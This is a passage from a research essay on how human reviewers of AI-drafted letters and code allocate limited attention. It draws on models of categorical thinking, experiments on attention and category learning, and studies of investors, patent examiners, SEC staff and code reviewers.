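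*A Categorical Model of Cognition and Biased Decision Making* (Fryer and Jackson, 2008) addresses rarity most directly. The decision-maker in its model has fewer categories than there are types of experience, and sorts past experiences so that those in each category differ as little as possible. The decision-maker then predicts that each new case will match the average of its category.

In their example, an employer has met 90 white and 10 black workers, and half of each group is highly skilled. That makes four types, with 45, 45, 5 and 5 members, but the employer has only three categories. Fryer and Jackson measure the cost of a merger by the total distance of its members from their average:

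- Merging the two groups of black workers costs 10 × 0.5 = 5.
- Merging the less skilled workers of both races costs 45 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.9 = 9.
- Merging the two groups of white workers costs 90 × 0.5 = 45.

The employer loses least by merging the two rare types. The employer then distinguishes skilled from unskilled white workers but expects average skill from every black worker, even when the evidence of skill is easy to see. A reviewer who sorted outputs this way would know the typical mistakes in each common kind of letter but would lump all the unusual letters together and have only a vague idea of what they are like.

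Pooling rare types isn't always a mistake, since *Categorization and Coordination* shows that coarse categories can give the best predictions when a person has few past experiences to learn from. Rarity doesn't always lead to pooling, either. Fryer and Jackson prove that the minority types are merged, and every majority type kept separate, only under strong conditions, including having nearly as many categories as types. In another of their examples, increasing the number of cases of one type from 70 to 90 makes predictions about that type slightly worse, because the best way to sort everything changes.

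The models also differ on what would help. Peng and Xiong's investor would go on to learn about individual firms if given more time or better tools. Fryer and Jackson's employer would sort workers exactly as before even after meeting ten times as many in the same proportions, because only additional categories make the sorting finer. Mullainathan's decision-maker also needs finer categories, and with enough of them comes close to weighing every possibility correctly.

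Graeber, Roth and Sammon (2026) found in *Coarse categories in a complex world* that stock returns respond more sensitively to earnings surprises of sizes that investors have often seen before. When a surprise is of an unfamiliar size, investors distinguish less finely between a large one and a larger one. On this point, the evidence favors coarse categories over Peng and Xiong's model, in which beliefs move by the same fraction of a surprise whatever its size.

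## Do people divide their attention as the category model predicts?

Peng and Xiong modeled what a calculating investor would do with limited attention, but did not test whether people behave that way. Bhui and Jiao (2023) tested this in *Attention Constraints and Learning in Categories*, using five experiments with preregistered predictions. They recruited 584 people in the United States for the first four and 299 for the fifth, all through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants mostly shifted their attention in the directions the theory predicts, though the shifts were modest. In one experiment, a larger group made participants' estimates spread out, whereas the theory predicted that they would cluster.

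### A game that records attention

Participants predicted the values of several invented stocks in one industry. As in Peng and Xiong's model, the value of each stock was the sum of an industry factor shared by all the stocks and a factor of its own. To learn about a factor, participants held the mouse over it, and a new, noisy reading appeared every half second until a timer ran out, usually after 12 seconds. They then entered a prediction for each stock, with no time limit. The smaller their squared errors, the larger their bonus, up to $6.

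Because participants could read only one factor at a time, the position of the mouse shows how they divided their attention. Bhui and Jiao summarize it as *category focus*, the share of time spent on the industry factor minus the average share spent on one stock's own factor. In their example, someone with 12 seconds and five stocks spends 7 seconds on the industry and 5 on the stocks. The average stock gets one second, so category focus is

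7/12 − 1/12 = 0.5.

Category focus is 0 when someone divides their attention equally among all six factors, 1 when they look only at the industry, and −0.2 when they never look at it.

### What moved attention toward the category

The theory predicts more category focus when the stocks are more alike, when there are more of them, and when time is short. In the first four experiments, each participant played ten rounds under one condition and ten under another. In Experiment 5, each condition had different participants. The table shows the estimated category focus in the first condition and how much it changed in the second.

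| Experiment | Change in conditions | Category focus at first | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Industry factor varies more than the stock factors instead of less | 0.069 | +0.053 | 0.026 to 0.079 |
| 2 | Eight stocks instead of two | 0.038 | +0.131 | 0.091 to 0.174 |
| 3 | 8 seconds instead of 20 | 0.129 | +0.030 | −0.006 to 0.066 |
| 4 | Readings vanish instead of staying on screen | 0.046 | +0.004 | −0.013 to 0.021 |
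| 5 | As in 1, but participants have to discover how much the factors vary | 0.048 | +0.028 | 0.012 to 0.043 |

The number of stocks had the largest effect. If the mouse was always over some factor, these estimates mean that participants with two stocks gave the industry about 4.3 of their 12 seconds, barely more than an equal share of 4 seconds. Those with eight stocks gave it about 3.1 seconds, which is less time but more than twice an equal share of 1.3 seconds.

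Of the three predictions, the one about time pressure matters most for an overloaded reviewer, but it has the weakest evidence. The interval for the effect includes zero. The result still passed the test that Bhui and Jiao had registered, which required a probability above 95% that the effect was positive, with an estimate of 95.6%.

In Experiment 4, participants had to remember readings that vanished as soon as the next one appeared. Bhui and Jiao expected this extra load to increase category focus, but it didn't. They later found that the theory predicts almost no effect under the conditions they had chosen, because the industry factor and the stock factors varied equally. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a heavy memory load makes people focus more on categories.

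Experiment 5 is closer to ordinary work, because nobody told the participants how much each factor varied or how accurate their predictions were. In the first ten rounds, the industry factor caused almost all the variation for half the participants, and the stocks' own factors caused almost all of it for the other half. Both groups started with the same category focus, which then rose by about 0.006 per round in the first group and fell by about 0.005 in the second. After round ten, all the factors began to vary equally, without any announcement. The gap between the groups narrowed as people noticed the change, but they kept some of the old habit, and the first group's category focus stayed higher for the rest of the game.

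Participants' estimates also tended to match the theory. In rounds where they focused more on the industry, their predictions for the stocks were more alike. Errors were largest when focus on the industry was very high or very low, because participants either learned too little about the differences between stocks or missed industry information that would have improved every prediction.

### How far people fell short of the best division

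Bhui and Jiao's *Attention constraints and learning in categories* (2020), an earlier report of three of the experiments, compares participants' attention with a calculated optimum. In every condition, their average focus on the category lay between an equal split and the optimum, so they shifted toward the category when they should have, but not far enough.

Poor eyesight or a wandering mind can't easily explain the shortfall in attention to the industry, because someone who extracts less from each reading has even more reason to concentrate on it. Mistaken beliefs about how much the factors varied don't fully explain the shortfall either. Bhui and Jiao calculated that some of it would remain even if participants thought the stocks' own factors varied twice as much as they did and the industry factor half as much.

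People also split things evenly in other settings, such as when they divide retirement savings among whatever funds a plan offers. Bhui and Jiao speculate that the habit protects people from ignoring a source that turns out to be crucial. In the game, the habit weakened with practice, mainly in the conditions that rewarded attention to the industry. A reviewer who is new to a queue might therefore spread attention more evenly than an experienced one, though the experiments did not involve reviewing.

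The 2020 analysis also excluded participants who failed questions about the rules or left the mouse idle for too long, which left 291 of 438. Its results therefore describe people who understood the task and kept working at it.

The timer fixed how much attention everyone had, but people outside the laboratory can look for longer when more is at stake. In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026) offer a way to check whether a person's choices are consistent with a fixed limit on attention. Under such a limit, stronger incentives change where people direct their attention but not how much they have.

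### Eight stocks and the latest numbers

The exception came in Experiment 2, where, at the same level of category focus, people with eight stocks made predictions that were further apart than those of people with two stocks. The predictions of people with eight stocks should have been closer together, because they have less time for each stock and so learn less about what makes any one of them different.

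To find out why, Bhui and Jiao fitted a model of how each participant turned readings into predictions. With eight stocks, participants gave more weight to readings about individual stocks and to the latest reading for each factor. The screen showed that latest reading as a number highlighted in red.

These readings were unreliable. The stocks' own factors typically varied by 5 points and the noise in a reading by 10, so a single reading of 20 should move the estimate of a stock's factor by only 4. A participant who moves it by 10 is mostly reacting to noise. Because the noise is different for each of the eight stocks, overreacting to it makes the predictions differ more from one another.

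The larger group led people to spend more of their time on the industry, as the theory predicts, but their beliefs depended more on a few prominent numbers about individual stocks. This complicates the claim that overloaded people think only in categories, since they may also rely on individual details, and not necessarily the informative ones.

Bhui and Jiao did not design the experiment to test this. The red numbers appeared with both two stocks and eight, and the latest reading was always the red one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of color from that of recency.

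### Investors outside the laboratory

Field studies of investors involve real money, but researchers have to infer attention from its effects. In *Attention allocation and return co-movement*, Huang, Huang and Lin (2019) used large lottery jackpots in Taiwan as a distraction. A jackpot grows until somebody picks the winning numbers, so the timing of large ones is unrelated to the stock market. If distracted investors save their remaining attention for news about the whole market, stocks should move together more on days with large jackpots. Huang and colleagues found that they did, especially the stocks that private investors prefer.

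Other signs suggest that investors were distracted. *The Cost of Distraction*, HKU Business School's summary of the study, reports that people traded fewer shares and made fewer Google searches about companies on large jackpot days.

The shift was small. In an earlier version of the paper, *Attention Allocation and Return Co-Movement* (2016), Huang and colleagues counted a jackpot as large if it exceeded 500 million Taiwan dollars, or about US$15 million. Across 817 firms, the average correlation between a stock and the market was 0.018 higher on days with large jackpots, an increase of about 4%. With a cutoff of 600 million, it was 0.038 higher. The average correlation between a stock and its own industry rose less than the correlation with the market, which fits Peng and Xiong's ordering.

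The response to news about individual firms fell much more. In the same version, share prices responded about 65% less to earnings surprises announced on large jackpot days, but they caught up within a week. An investor who misses an earnings report can still read it a few days later, and other traders will act on it in the meantime.

Prices combine the decisions of many people, so they can't show how any one investor divided their attention that day. Some investors may have stopped following the market while others carried on as usual. The published study does rule out one competing explanation, that a gambling mood drives the effect.

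Professional investors also seem to shift their attention. Kacperczyk, Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp (2016), in *A Rational Theory of Mutual Funds' Attention Allocation*, argue that fund managers should study the whole economy in recessions and individual firms in better times. The reasoning is the same as in Bhui and Jiao's first experiment. In US data for 1980 to 2005, an average stock's risk from the whole market was about 20% higher in recessions, while its firm-specific risk hardly changed.

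Kacperczyk and colleagues had no record of what fund managers read, so they inferred the managers' attention from the stocks they held. A manager needs some knowledge of a coming change in the economy to systematically hold the right stocks for it. The working paper, *Rational Attention Allocation Over the Business Cycle* (2009, revised 2015), covers 3,477 funds. In recessions, the funds' holdings predicted industrial production better than in other periods and individual firms' earnings less well. Each measure changed by about a tenth of its standard deviation.

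The funds' portfolios also became more different in recessions. Kacperczyk and colleagues had predicted this, because managers who all study the economy still receive different information about it and place different bets. Attention to a category makes one person's estimates of its members more alike without making different people agree. The finding also counts against the idea that managers simply copied each other for fear of losing their jobs, which would have made their portfolios more similar. But recessions change many things besides attention, and the evidence that managers chose to shift their attention remains indirect.

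### Where people look while they learn a category

Bhui and Jiao told their participants which stocks belonged together, but reviewers often have to work out for themselves which features separate a sound case from a faulty one. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning since the 1960s, and eye-tracking lets them see where people look as they learn.

In *Eyetracking and Selective Attention in Category Learning*, Rehder and Hoffman (2003) asked 72 students to sort eight items into two groups. Each item consisted of three symbols, set far apart on the screen, and each symbol could take one of two forms. After every answer, the students heard a chime if they were right and a buzz if they were wrong. Some students needed only one symbol to determine the group, while others needed two or all three.

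Almost all the students learned to look only at the symbols they needed. By the end, 17 of the 18 students whose rule depended on one symbol were looking at that symbol alone, and 16 of the 18 whose rule depended on two symbols had stopped looking at the third.

Most students shifted their attention abruptly. One student looked at all three symbols on most of the early trials and made about as many mistakes as someone guessing. The student made no mistakes after trial 20, and from trial 22 until the session ended at trial 56 looked only at the symbol that mattered. Because students found the rule at different times, the average across all of them looks like a gradual shift.

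This narrowing saves time as long as the rule holds. Its drawback is *learned inattention*, the tendency to keep ignoring a once-useless feature after it starts to matter. For 35 trials, that student gathered no information about two of the three symbols, so only the buzz would have revealed that one of them had become important. A developer who has found over several months that an agent's formatting never causes trouble will also stop looking at it, but reviewers rarely get a signal like the buzz when something they ignore starts to matter.

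People don't always find the best way to divide their attention in such tasks. Matsuka and Corter argue in *Observed attention allocation processes in category learning* that one reason is the time and effort needed to get information, which can lead learners to adopt a different strategy. In the eye-tracking experiment, looking at another symbol took a fraction of a second. Checking a dose against a patient's record takes much longer, so people may skip that check even when it would be useful.

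### Exceptions to a known rule

A third group of Rehder and Hoffman's students had a rule with exceptions. Sorting by any one symbol gave the right answer for six of the eight items, and the other two were exceptions. All 15 students who learned to sort the items were still looking at all three symbols at the end. Knowing about the exceptions kept them from narrowing their attention.

People also remember such exceptions well. In category-learning experiments that Yasuaki Sakamoto and Bradley Love published in 2004, participants were later better at recognizing items that broke a rule than items that followed it. They remembered the exceptions better when the rule was more prominent.

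This is evidence against a simple version of the claim that reviewers miss odd cases. A clear expectation can make an odd case stand out. A doctor who expects a clinic's letters about a certain drug to mention a blood test may notice at once when one doesn't, and may remember that letter for weeks.

But participants in these experiments looked at every item and found out which answers were wrong. A reviewer who never opens a letter can't notice that it breaks a rule, however well they know the rule. Many errors don't break any visible pattern. If an appointment is on the 15th, a letter that lists it on the 14th looks as normal as a correct one. The experiments also tested whether people remembered exceptions they had already seen, not whether they could find a new one among hundreds of ordinary cases.

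### Learning traps

More experience would solve many of these problems if people always learned from it. They may not, because their beliefs determine what they look at and therefore what they can learn. Joshua Schwartzstein modeled this in 2014 with a person who makes forecasts and records only the information that currently seems useful. The person reasons correctly from those records but never asks what might be missing from them.

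Suppose an office uses software to draft letters, and 20% of the letters based on scanned records contain an error, compared with 2% of the rest. Scans are the basis for 60% of long letters and 10% of short ones. A reviewer who notices only length will find errors in 12.8% of long letters and 3.8% of short ones, and will conclude that long letters are the problem. Further weeks of records will reinforce that conclusion. The reviewer will also see short letters based on scans as among the safest, although one in five contains an error.

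This reviewer reads both long and short letters and still draws the wrong conclusion. The problem gets worse if the reviewer also uses that belief to choose which letters to open. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) call a false belief that persists despite extensive experience a *learning trap*. Their earlier paper, *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (2015), starts from the hot stove effect, in which someone who wrongly believes that an option is bad avoids it and so never gets the information that would correct the belief.

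In one of their tasks, participants repeatedly decided whether to open a package. Opening it lost them a point if it was both blue and square and earned a point otherwise, while leaving it closed earned nothing. Someone who loses points on a few blue squares may decide that blue is bad and leave all blue packages closed, including those that aren't square and would have earned a point.

If all four combinations of color and shape are equally common, a person who avoids only blue squares earns an average of 0.75 points per package, and one who avoids everything blue earns 0.5. The second person never loses another point, so they get no sign that their rule is wrong. Participants who learned the result only for packages they opened tended to rely on one feature, while those who also saw what the unopened packages would have brought tended to use both.

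Adults seem especially prone to such traps. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* reports that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a task of this kind and learned its true structure better. Exploring can bring more losses, which adults who want a good score have reason to avoid.

Reviewers fall into the trap when they wrongly trust a group of letters, as with the unflagged pile in the running example. If they wrongly expect a group to be full of errors, they will keep opening the letters, find little wrong and change their minds. But they may never find out that their trust was misplaced unless a patient or a colleague complains, and some errors are less likely to draw complaints than others. A patient will soon report an appointment letter that names a day when the clinic is closed, but may never find out that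 a letter left out a blood test.

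## How does a reviewer's problem differ from an investor's?

The investor in Peng and Xiong's model owns a little of every asset and cares only about the combined result. A reviewer of AI output has to care about each case, because a correct letter to one patient does not help another who receives the wrong dose. Reviewers and investors also differ in what they may do, what they find out afterwards, who corrects them and how they earn their pay. Most of these differences weaken the argument for studying categories before individual cases, but the chance to fix many cases at once strengthens it.

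### What each of them loses

If an investor overestimates one firm's payoff by $5 and underestimates another's by $5, the forecast of the total is still exact, and the errors don't affect any spending decision that depends on that total. Usually such errors only partly cancel.

A reviewer's missed errors add up. If each of ten letters has a 10% chance of going out with an error, one bad letter goes out on average, and the nine good ones don't make up for it. Opposite mistakes don't cancel out either. A reviewer who flags a sound letter and passes a faulty one has counted the right number of errors, but has wasted a colleague's time and let an error through.

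Some people in the same office do have the investor's problem. A manager deciding whether to keep the drafting software may need only the total number of errors, and when estimating that total, overestimates for some kinds of letter partly offset underestimates for others.

To see how much the loss matters, take the earlier example of ten firms in one sector, where every factor has a variance of 1. For the investor, uncertainty about the shared factor counts 100 times as much as uncertainty about one member. Now let the loss be the sum of ten separate squared errors. A mistake about the shared factor enters each of the ten once, so it counts only 10 times as much. With F units of attention on the shared factor and Gⱼ on member j, the remaining loss is

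10e^(−F) + e^(−G₁) + … + e^(−G₁₀).

For the reviewer, another unit on the shared factor is worth more than a unit on a member until 10e^(−F) falls to 1, when F is ln 10, or about 2.3 units. The corresponding figure for the investor is 4.6 units.

| Units of attention | Shared factor, if the total matters | Each member | Shared factor, if errors add up | Each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
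| 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.6 |

With equal variances, the category still comes first, but its head start is half as long as the investor's for any group size, because ln n is half of ln n². The order also reverses more easily, with members coming first once the typical surprise about a member is more than about 3.2 times the typical surprise about the shared factor, compared with 10 times for the investor.

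Stopping early also leaves more uncertainty when errors add up. Before turning to the members, the investor has removed 90% of the uncertainty that matters, but someone with ten separate possible errors has removed only 45%.

The stock game from the previous section used this second kind of loss, because Bhui and Jiao scored the error on each stock separately. Category focus still rose with the number of stocks, so it keeps some value, though less, when errors are counted separately.

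### What a category can teach a reviewer

The reworked loss still describes forecasting, whereas a reviewer has to find errors. When errors are scattered, the cases in a category share nothing useful except their error rate. A reviewer who learns that 25% of referral letters contain an error, rather than the expected 5%, can expect an average of 2.5 bad letters in a batch of ten but still has to open all ten to find them.

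Knowing the rate helps a reviewer choose a pile and decide how much checking time to ask for. But it may not help much when the budget is fixed, as with the unflagged pile in the running example.

A shared fault changes the calculation. Suppose there is a probability p that an outdated table has put a wrong dose in all ten letters. Each letter also has a probability q of containing an error of its own. The reviewer can check the table or read a letter, and in either place needs k minutes on average to find an error that is there. After V₀ minutes on the table and Vⱼ minutes on letter j, the expected number of errors left is

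10p e^(−V₀/k) + q e^(−V₁/k) + … + q e^(−V₁₀/k).

This is the reworked loss with probabilities in place of variances. If p and q are equal, the reviewer should spend the first k ln 10 minutes on the table, or about 11.5 minutes when k is 5. If the shared fault is less than a tenth as likely as an error in any given letter, the reviewer should start with the letters.

The more letters draw on the table, the stronger the case for checking it first. With 1,000 letters, checking it first is better unless a fault in it is less than a thousandth as likely as an error in a given letter. AI systems often produce this much output from one source, so a reviewer may have more reason to look for a common cause than the ten-letter case suggests.

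This advantage depends on what happens after the discovery. If a doctor corrects the dose in one letter and tells nobody, the other nine still go out uncorrected. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer can inspect the table directly. Many reviewers see only the finished letters, so they have to learn about the category by reading its members, whereas Peng and Xiong's investor studies the category and its members separately. In that case, the first letter from a batch deserves a closer reading than the tenth, because it may reveal a fault in the other nine.

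### What each of them may do

An investor who knows little about a firm can hold fewer of its shares or none, but reviewers seldom choose what enters their queue. They can usually release a case, repair it, reject it or pass it to someone else, though some don't have all of these options.

The rule for cases the reviewer has no time to read is just as important. If unread letters go out automatically, a shortage of time lets errors through, and if they wait for approval, it causes delays. An investor's forecast for a firm they haven't studied is as likely to be too high as too low, but reviewers who must release anything they can't fault will make most of their mistakes by releasing flawed work.

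### Feedback and correction by others

The investor in the model receives a dividend from every firm in the next period, including the firms that got no attention. A reviewer sees the errors they caught but hears about only some of the ones they missed. Peng and Xiong cite psychological research in which people were especially overconfident when judgments were difficult and feedback was noisy and delayed. They count stock valuation as such a task, and reviewing letters seems at least as good an example.

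However, people can also learn without outside feedback. Participants in Bhui and Jiao's first four experiments saw the true values after every round, but those in the fifth adjusted their attention using the readings alone. A reviewer can similarly estimate an error rate from letters they have read closely, though not from those they never open.

Peng and Xiong's theory does not include a market that corrects an investor's mistakes, so it can't support the claim that investors get corrected and reviewers don't. Their investor does not learn from prices, because they argue that this requires knowledge of other traders' motives that private investors usually lack. To explain why professionals don't trade the mispricing away, they rely on earlier work on the limits of arbitrage: someone who bets against a mistaken crowd can lose money if the crowd becomes more mistaken first. In real markets,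 other traders do correct some errors. Taiwanese share prices, for example, caught up with neglected earnings news within a week.

Peng and Xiong also point out that private investors read the same newspapers and analysts' reports, so their errors don't cancel out. The same problem can arise with a second reviewer. Suppose two doctors each catch 70% of errors. If they miss errors independently, only 9% get past both. But if both rely on the same faulty summary of the patient's record and miss the same errors, 30% get past, as many as with one doctor.

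### How each of them is paid

An investor keeps the gains from good decisions and bears the losses from bad ones. A reviewer who lets an error through may lose nothing, since the harm falls on a patient or a customer. Employers tend to set targets for finished cases because these are far easier to measure than missed errors.

US patent examiners work under such a system. They earn at most two credits per application, mainly for issuing a first decision and for closing the case, and the Patent Office checks every two weeks whether they are meeting their quota. The office also has a financial stake in the outcome. Wasserman testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that the fees for examining applications cover less than half the cost. The office makes up much of the difference with fees it collects only if it grants a patent.

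### Patent examiners with fewer hours

A patent examiner's job resembles a reviewer's. A supervisor assigns applications largely at random, so examiners can't pick the easy ones. The law presumes an application is valid, and an examiner has to grant the patent unless they can state a reason to reject it. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, including the search for earlier inventions.

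Each promotion up the pay scale cuts those hours by roughly 10% to 15%, so an examiner at grade GS-14 gets about half as long as one at GS-7. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, the allotment falls from 45.1 hours to 23.4. To study what examiners do with less time, Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. Their data covered more than 1.1 million applications and about 9,000 examiners.

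| Measure | Average | Change from GS-7 to GS-14 | Same, allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 68% | +18.6 points | +10.3 points |
| Share of rejections for obviousness | 45% | −5.0 points | −4.6 points |
| Share of cited earlier work that the examiner found | 55% | −5.1 points | −2.0 points |
| US patents that Europe and Japan also granted | 44% | not reported | −7.0 points |

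Examiners with less time granted more patents and appear to have searched less. They also cut back most on rejections for obviousness, which take the longest. An examiner can show that an invention isn't new with one earlier document that covers it, but showing that it is obvious usually requires combining several documents and explaining why a skilled person would have done the same. After promotion, rejections for obviousness fell, while rejections for other reasons leveled off.

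To test whether the additional patents were worse, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. As the last row of the table shows, the US patents in this group that examiners had granted at GS-14 were less likely to succeed in both places.

Experience doesn't explain the pattern, because grant rates jumped when examiners moved up a grade and tended to fall during the years they stayed there. By the ninth year at GS-14, an examiner's grant rate was more than 5 percentage points below its level on arrival. Examiners may gradually learn to find good reasons for rejection within the hours they have, until the next promotion reduces those hours.

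Looser supervision is harder to rule out. Examiners gain more authority to sign off their own work at the last two promotions, so they may become less careful. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which didn't formally change supervision, though supervisors may have relaxed informally. Frakes and Wasserman argue that careless examiners would have no reason to neglect obviousness in particular, and that supervisors would have to relax at each promotion and then tighten again to produce the pattern. These arguments make time pressure the more likely explanation but don't prove it.

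The foreign decisions are also only a rough standard and can't show which patents were invalid. The data don't show how examiners divided their hours among applications, or whether they relied on what they knew about a technology as a whole. The study is therefore good evidence on how a shortage of time affects scrutiny, but it provides little evidence about category focus.

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner gets, the patent office would grant 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. Courts can cancel a bad patent later, but only a small fraction of patents reach them. By a rough calculation, the longer hours would save more in litigation than they would add in examiners' pay.

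### SEC staff in the busy season

Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) read company annual reports, which investors also use. They look for missing or misleading information and write a comment letter to the company if they find a problem. The law requires them to review every company at least once every three years and to consider signs of risk or importance, such as a recent correction to the accounts, a volatile share price or a large market value.

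Most companies end their financial year in December, so many reports arrive together. *How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities* (Gunny and Hermis, 2019) compares companies that report in this busy season with the rest. Its sample contains 26,620 annual reports for 2005 to 2013, of which 28% led to a comment letter.

After allowing for company size and other differences, they estimate that staff who reviewed a company with a December year-end were about 1.6% less likely to send it a letter. The letters staff did send raised serious matters more often. In the busy season, the odds of a letter leading a company to correct its published accounts were an estimated 26% higher, and the odds that staff used it to question when the company counted its sales as revenue were about 12% higher. Letters also took longer to arrive, though the delay was shorter for large companies.

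This is roughly what Koopman's rule recommends when some errors do more harm than others. But the share of letters about serious problems can also rise because staff stop writing about minor ones, even if no one looks harder for serious problems. Either way, the staff seem to have spent their time where it mattered most.

Gunny and Hermis also checked whether the SEC missed serious problems more often at December companies. They counted later corrections to 16,249 reports that the SEC had very likely reviewed, excluding corrections prompted by its letters. These corrections were no more common among December companies. That is mildly reassuring, but the count includes only problems that someone eventually found, so it may miss the most elusive errors.

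The evidence for a drop in letters is also fragile. In the raw data, companies with a December year-end were more likely to receive a letter, apparently because many of them are large. The negative effect appears only in a statistical model that estimates which reports the staff reviewed, since the researchers couldn't observe reviews that ended without a letter. And a December year-end is a crude measure of workload, because it doesn't show how busy a particular member of staff was.

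Individual differences matter in review work, but Peng and Xiong's model has a single representative investor and so cannot include them. Do and Zhang found that SEC staff have personal styles, and that companies were less likely to correct their accounts later when the reviewer was a certified public accountant. Staff also scrutinized a company less intensively when they resembled the person who answered its letters.

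There is also slight evidence of category learning. The SEC assigns companies to offices by industry, and PwC's *The SEC Filing Review Process* suggests that this might explain why several companies in one industry get very similar comments at about the same time. A reviewer who finds a problem in one report may then look for it in the next. But the companies might simply share the problem, in which case a good reviewer would treat them alike.

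SEC staff under pressure could delay letters because they have no deadline for sending them. Patent examiners had to keep closing cases, and the quality of their decisions seems to have suffered. Reviewers of AI output may respond either way, depending on whether their employer lets unfinished cases wait.

### Which predictions carry over

| Prediction for investors | For reviewers of AI output | Reason |
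|---|---|---|
| Attention should go first where it reduces the loss fastest | Carries over | The same calculation works when errors add up |
| People with less time study individual cases less closely | Probably carries over | Frakes and Wasserman found signs of less searching and fewer of the slowest rejections |
| The category should come before its members | Weakens | Its head start is half as long, and scattered errors leave only an error rate to learn. A shared fault that someone can repair at its source strengthens the case again |
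| Very busy people ignore individual cases altogether | Untested | Neither study of professionals recorded how they divided their time |
| Overconfident people overreact to news about a category | Untested | Neither study measured how reviewers treat a category after finding an error in it |

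## Which cues decide what reviewers look at?

The investors in the category models direct their attention using what they know about the odds. Reviewers also see cues on their screens, such as a label or warning on a case or its place at the top of the list. These cues can attract attention whether or not they help anyone find errors. Experiments with code reviewers and with people who search medical images have measured how strongly cues attract attention and, in some cases, how much they hurt performance.

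### Salience and goals

In *Salience*, a 2022 review, the economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer describe a thing as *salient* when it draws attention because it contrasts with its surroundings, is surprising given what a person remembers, or is prominent. In a review queue, an 800-line change contrasts with the 20-line changes around it, a payment request from an agent that has only ever read files is surprising, and a red banner at the top of the screen is prominent. Psychologists call this kind of attention bottom-up. Attention is top-down, or *goal-directed*, when a person looks somewhere because they expect to find what they need there. For example, a doctor might open the medication list because wrong doses do the most harm.

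Bordalo and colleagues' models of choice turn contrast into a number. One simple version compares a value a with the average ā of the alternatives:

σ = |a − ā| / (a + ā).

A 60-line change in a queue that averages 20 lines has a contrast of 40/80, or 0.5. A 440-line change in a queue that averages 400 lines is also 40 lines above average, but its contrast is only 40/840, or about 0.05. The reviewer then gives the less salient attribute only a fraction δ of the weight it deserves relative to the more salient one. If length is more salient than potential harm and δ is 0.5, the reviewer will give length twice as much weight relative to harm as they should. The formula does not account for whether long changes contain more errors.

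Many cues both attract the eye and carry information. A red flag on a doubtful letter is prominent, but in the running example a flagged output is also 30 times as likely to be wrong, so even a reviewer whose eye wasn't drawn to red would read it first. Bhui and Jiao's stock game had a similar problem, because the latest number was also the only red one. Experimenters can separate the effects of prominence and information by changing the cue while keeping the case the same, or by keeping the cue's appearance the same while changing how often it is right.

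### Code labeled as AI-generated

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues took the first approach in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026). They used an eye tracker to record where 32 practitioners from 20 software organizations looked while reviewing four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code before ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot came out, but in two of the four files, a highlighted comment attributed one or two passages to an invented AI tool called CodeForgeAI. Other participants saw the same passages without the comment, so any difference in how people read them came from the labeling.

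Participants looked longer at the labeled passages, as measured by total fixation time, which counts only moments when the eye rests on one spot for more than 200 milliseconds. The label added about 5 seconds on a six-line passage that usually took about 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds (60%) on a more complex passage of 25 lines. It made no meaningful difference on very short passages.

People scanned the code the same way with or without the label. Between fixations the eye makes quick jumps called saccades, which are short when someone reads line by line and long when they skim. The average jump was about 85 to 110 pixels in both cases. Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on labeled code but did not review it more thoroughly, although several participants believed they had.

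The length of these jumps is an incomplete measure of thoroughness. Someone who carefully reads a passage twice makes jumps of the same length as someone who reads it once, but may well find more. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files but did not score whether participants found them, so the extra seconds may or may not have helped participants find any. They also don't report whether labeled passages took time away from the unlabeled code around them. That result would matter more for the claim that reviewers check salient categories at the expense of the rest.

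The experiment also can't isolate salience, because the comment highlighted the passage, attributed it to an AI tool and included the instruction that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used that instruction in their review, some to check whether the code did what its author had asked for. Twelve said they looked for different things in labeled code. Those who trusted AI tools more tended to check style and consistency, while those who trusted them less concentrated on logic. These changes are goal-directed, and the highlighting can't easily explain why complex passages gained more time, because it was the same on simple ones. One game developer said that strangely complex code from a person probably has a reason behind it, but that the same oddity in AI code stands out at once.

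An earlier eye-tracking study suggests that a label can also change where people look. According to Khojah and colleagues, Bertram and co-authors found in 2020 that reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to its tests when they believed a machine had written the patch. The tests are a sensible place to look when a reviewer can't ask the author what the code should do, but this shift leaves less attention for mistakes in the code that the tests don't cover.

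A label seems to affect where people look more reliably than what they decide. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, summarize three experiments on code with a stated origin:

- Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject a code revision and found no clear effect of labeling it as human or AI work. More complex code did make developers more likely to accept incorrect revisions.
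- Yu Huang and colleagues found that 37 students accepted machine-labeled changes slightly less often.
- Tang and colleagues told some of their 28 participants that a language model had written the code. Those participants put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better at repairing the code.

Tang's result is the most encouraging of the three, but the participants had to fix the code themselves, and people have more reason to understand code they must fix than code they only approve or reject.

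### Labels for urgency and seniority

Other labels also lengthen review. In Yabesi, Amini and colleagues' *An Eye for Trust* (2026), 37 students each reviewed six fixes to a charting program. The researchers varied whether a fix had high or low priority and whether its author was a senior developer paid $100 an hour or a junior one paid $40.

| Measure | High priority | Low priority | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
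| Time per fix | 449 seconds | 406 seconds | 0.04 |
| Total fixation time | 271 seconds | 236 seconds | 0.03 |
| Correct decisions | 70% | 63% | 0.3 |
| Fixes accepted | 56% | 50% | 0.5 |

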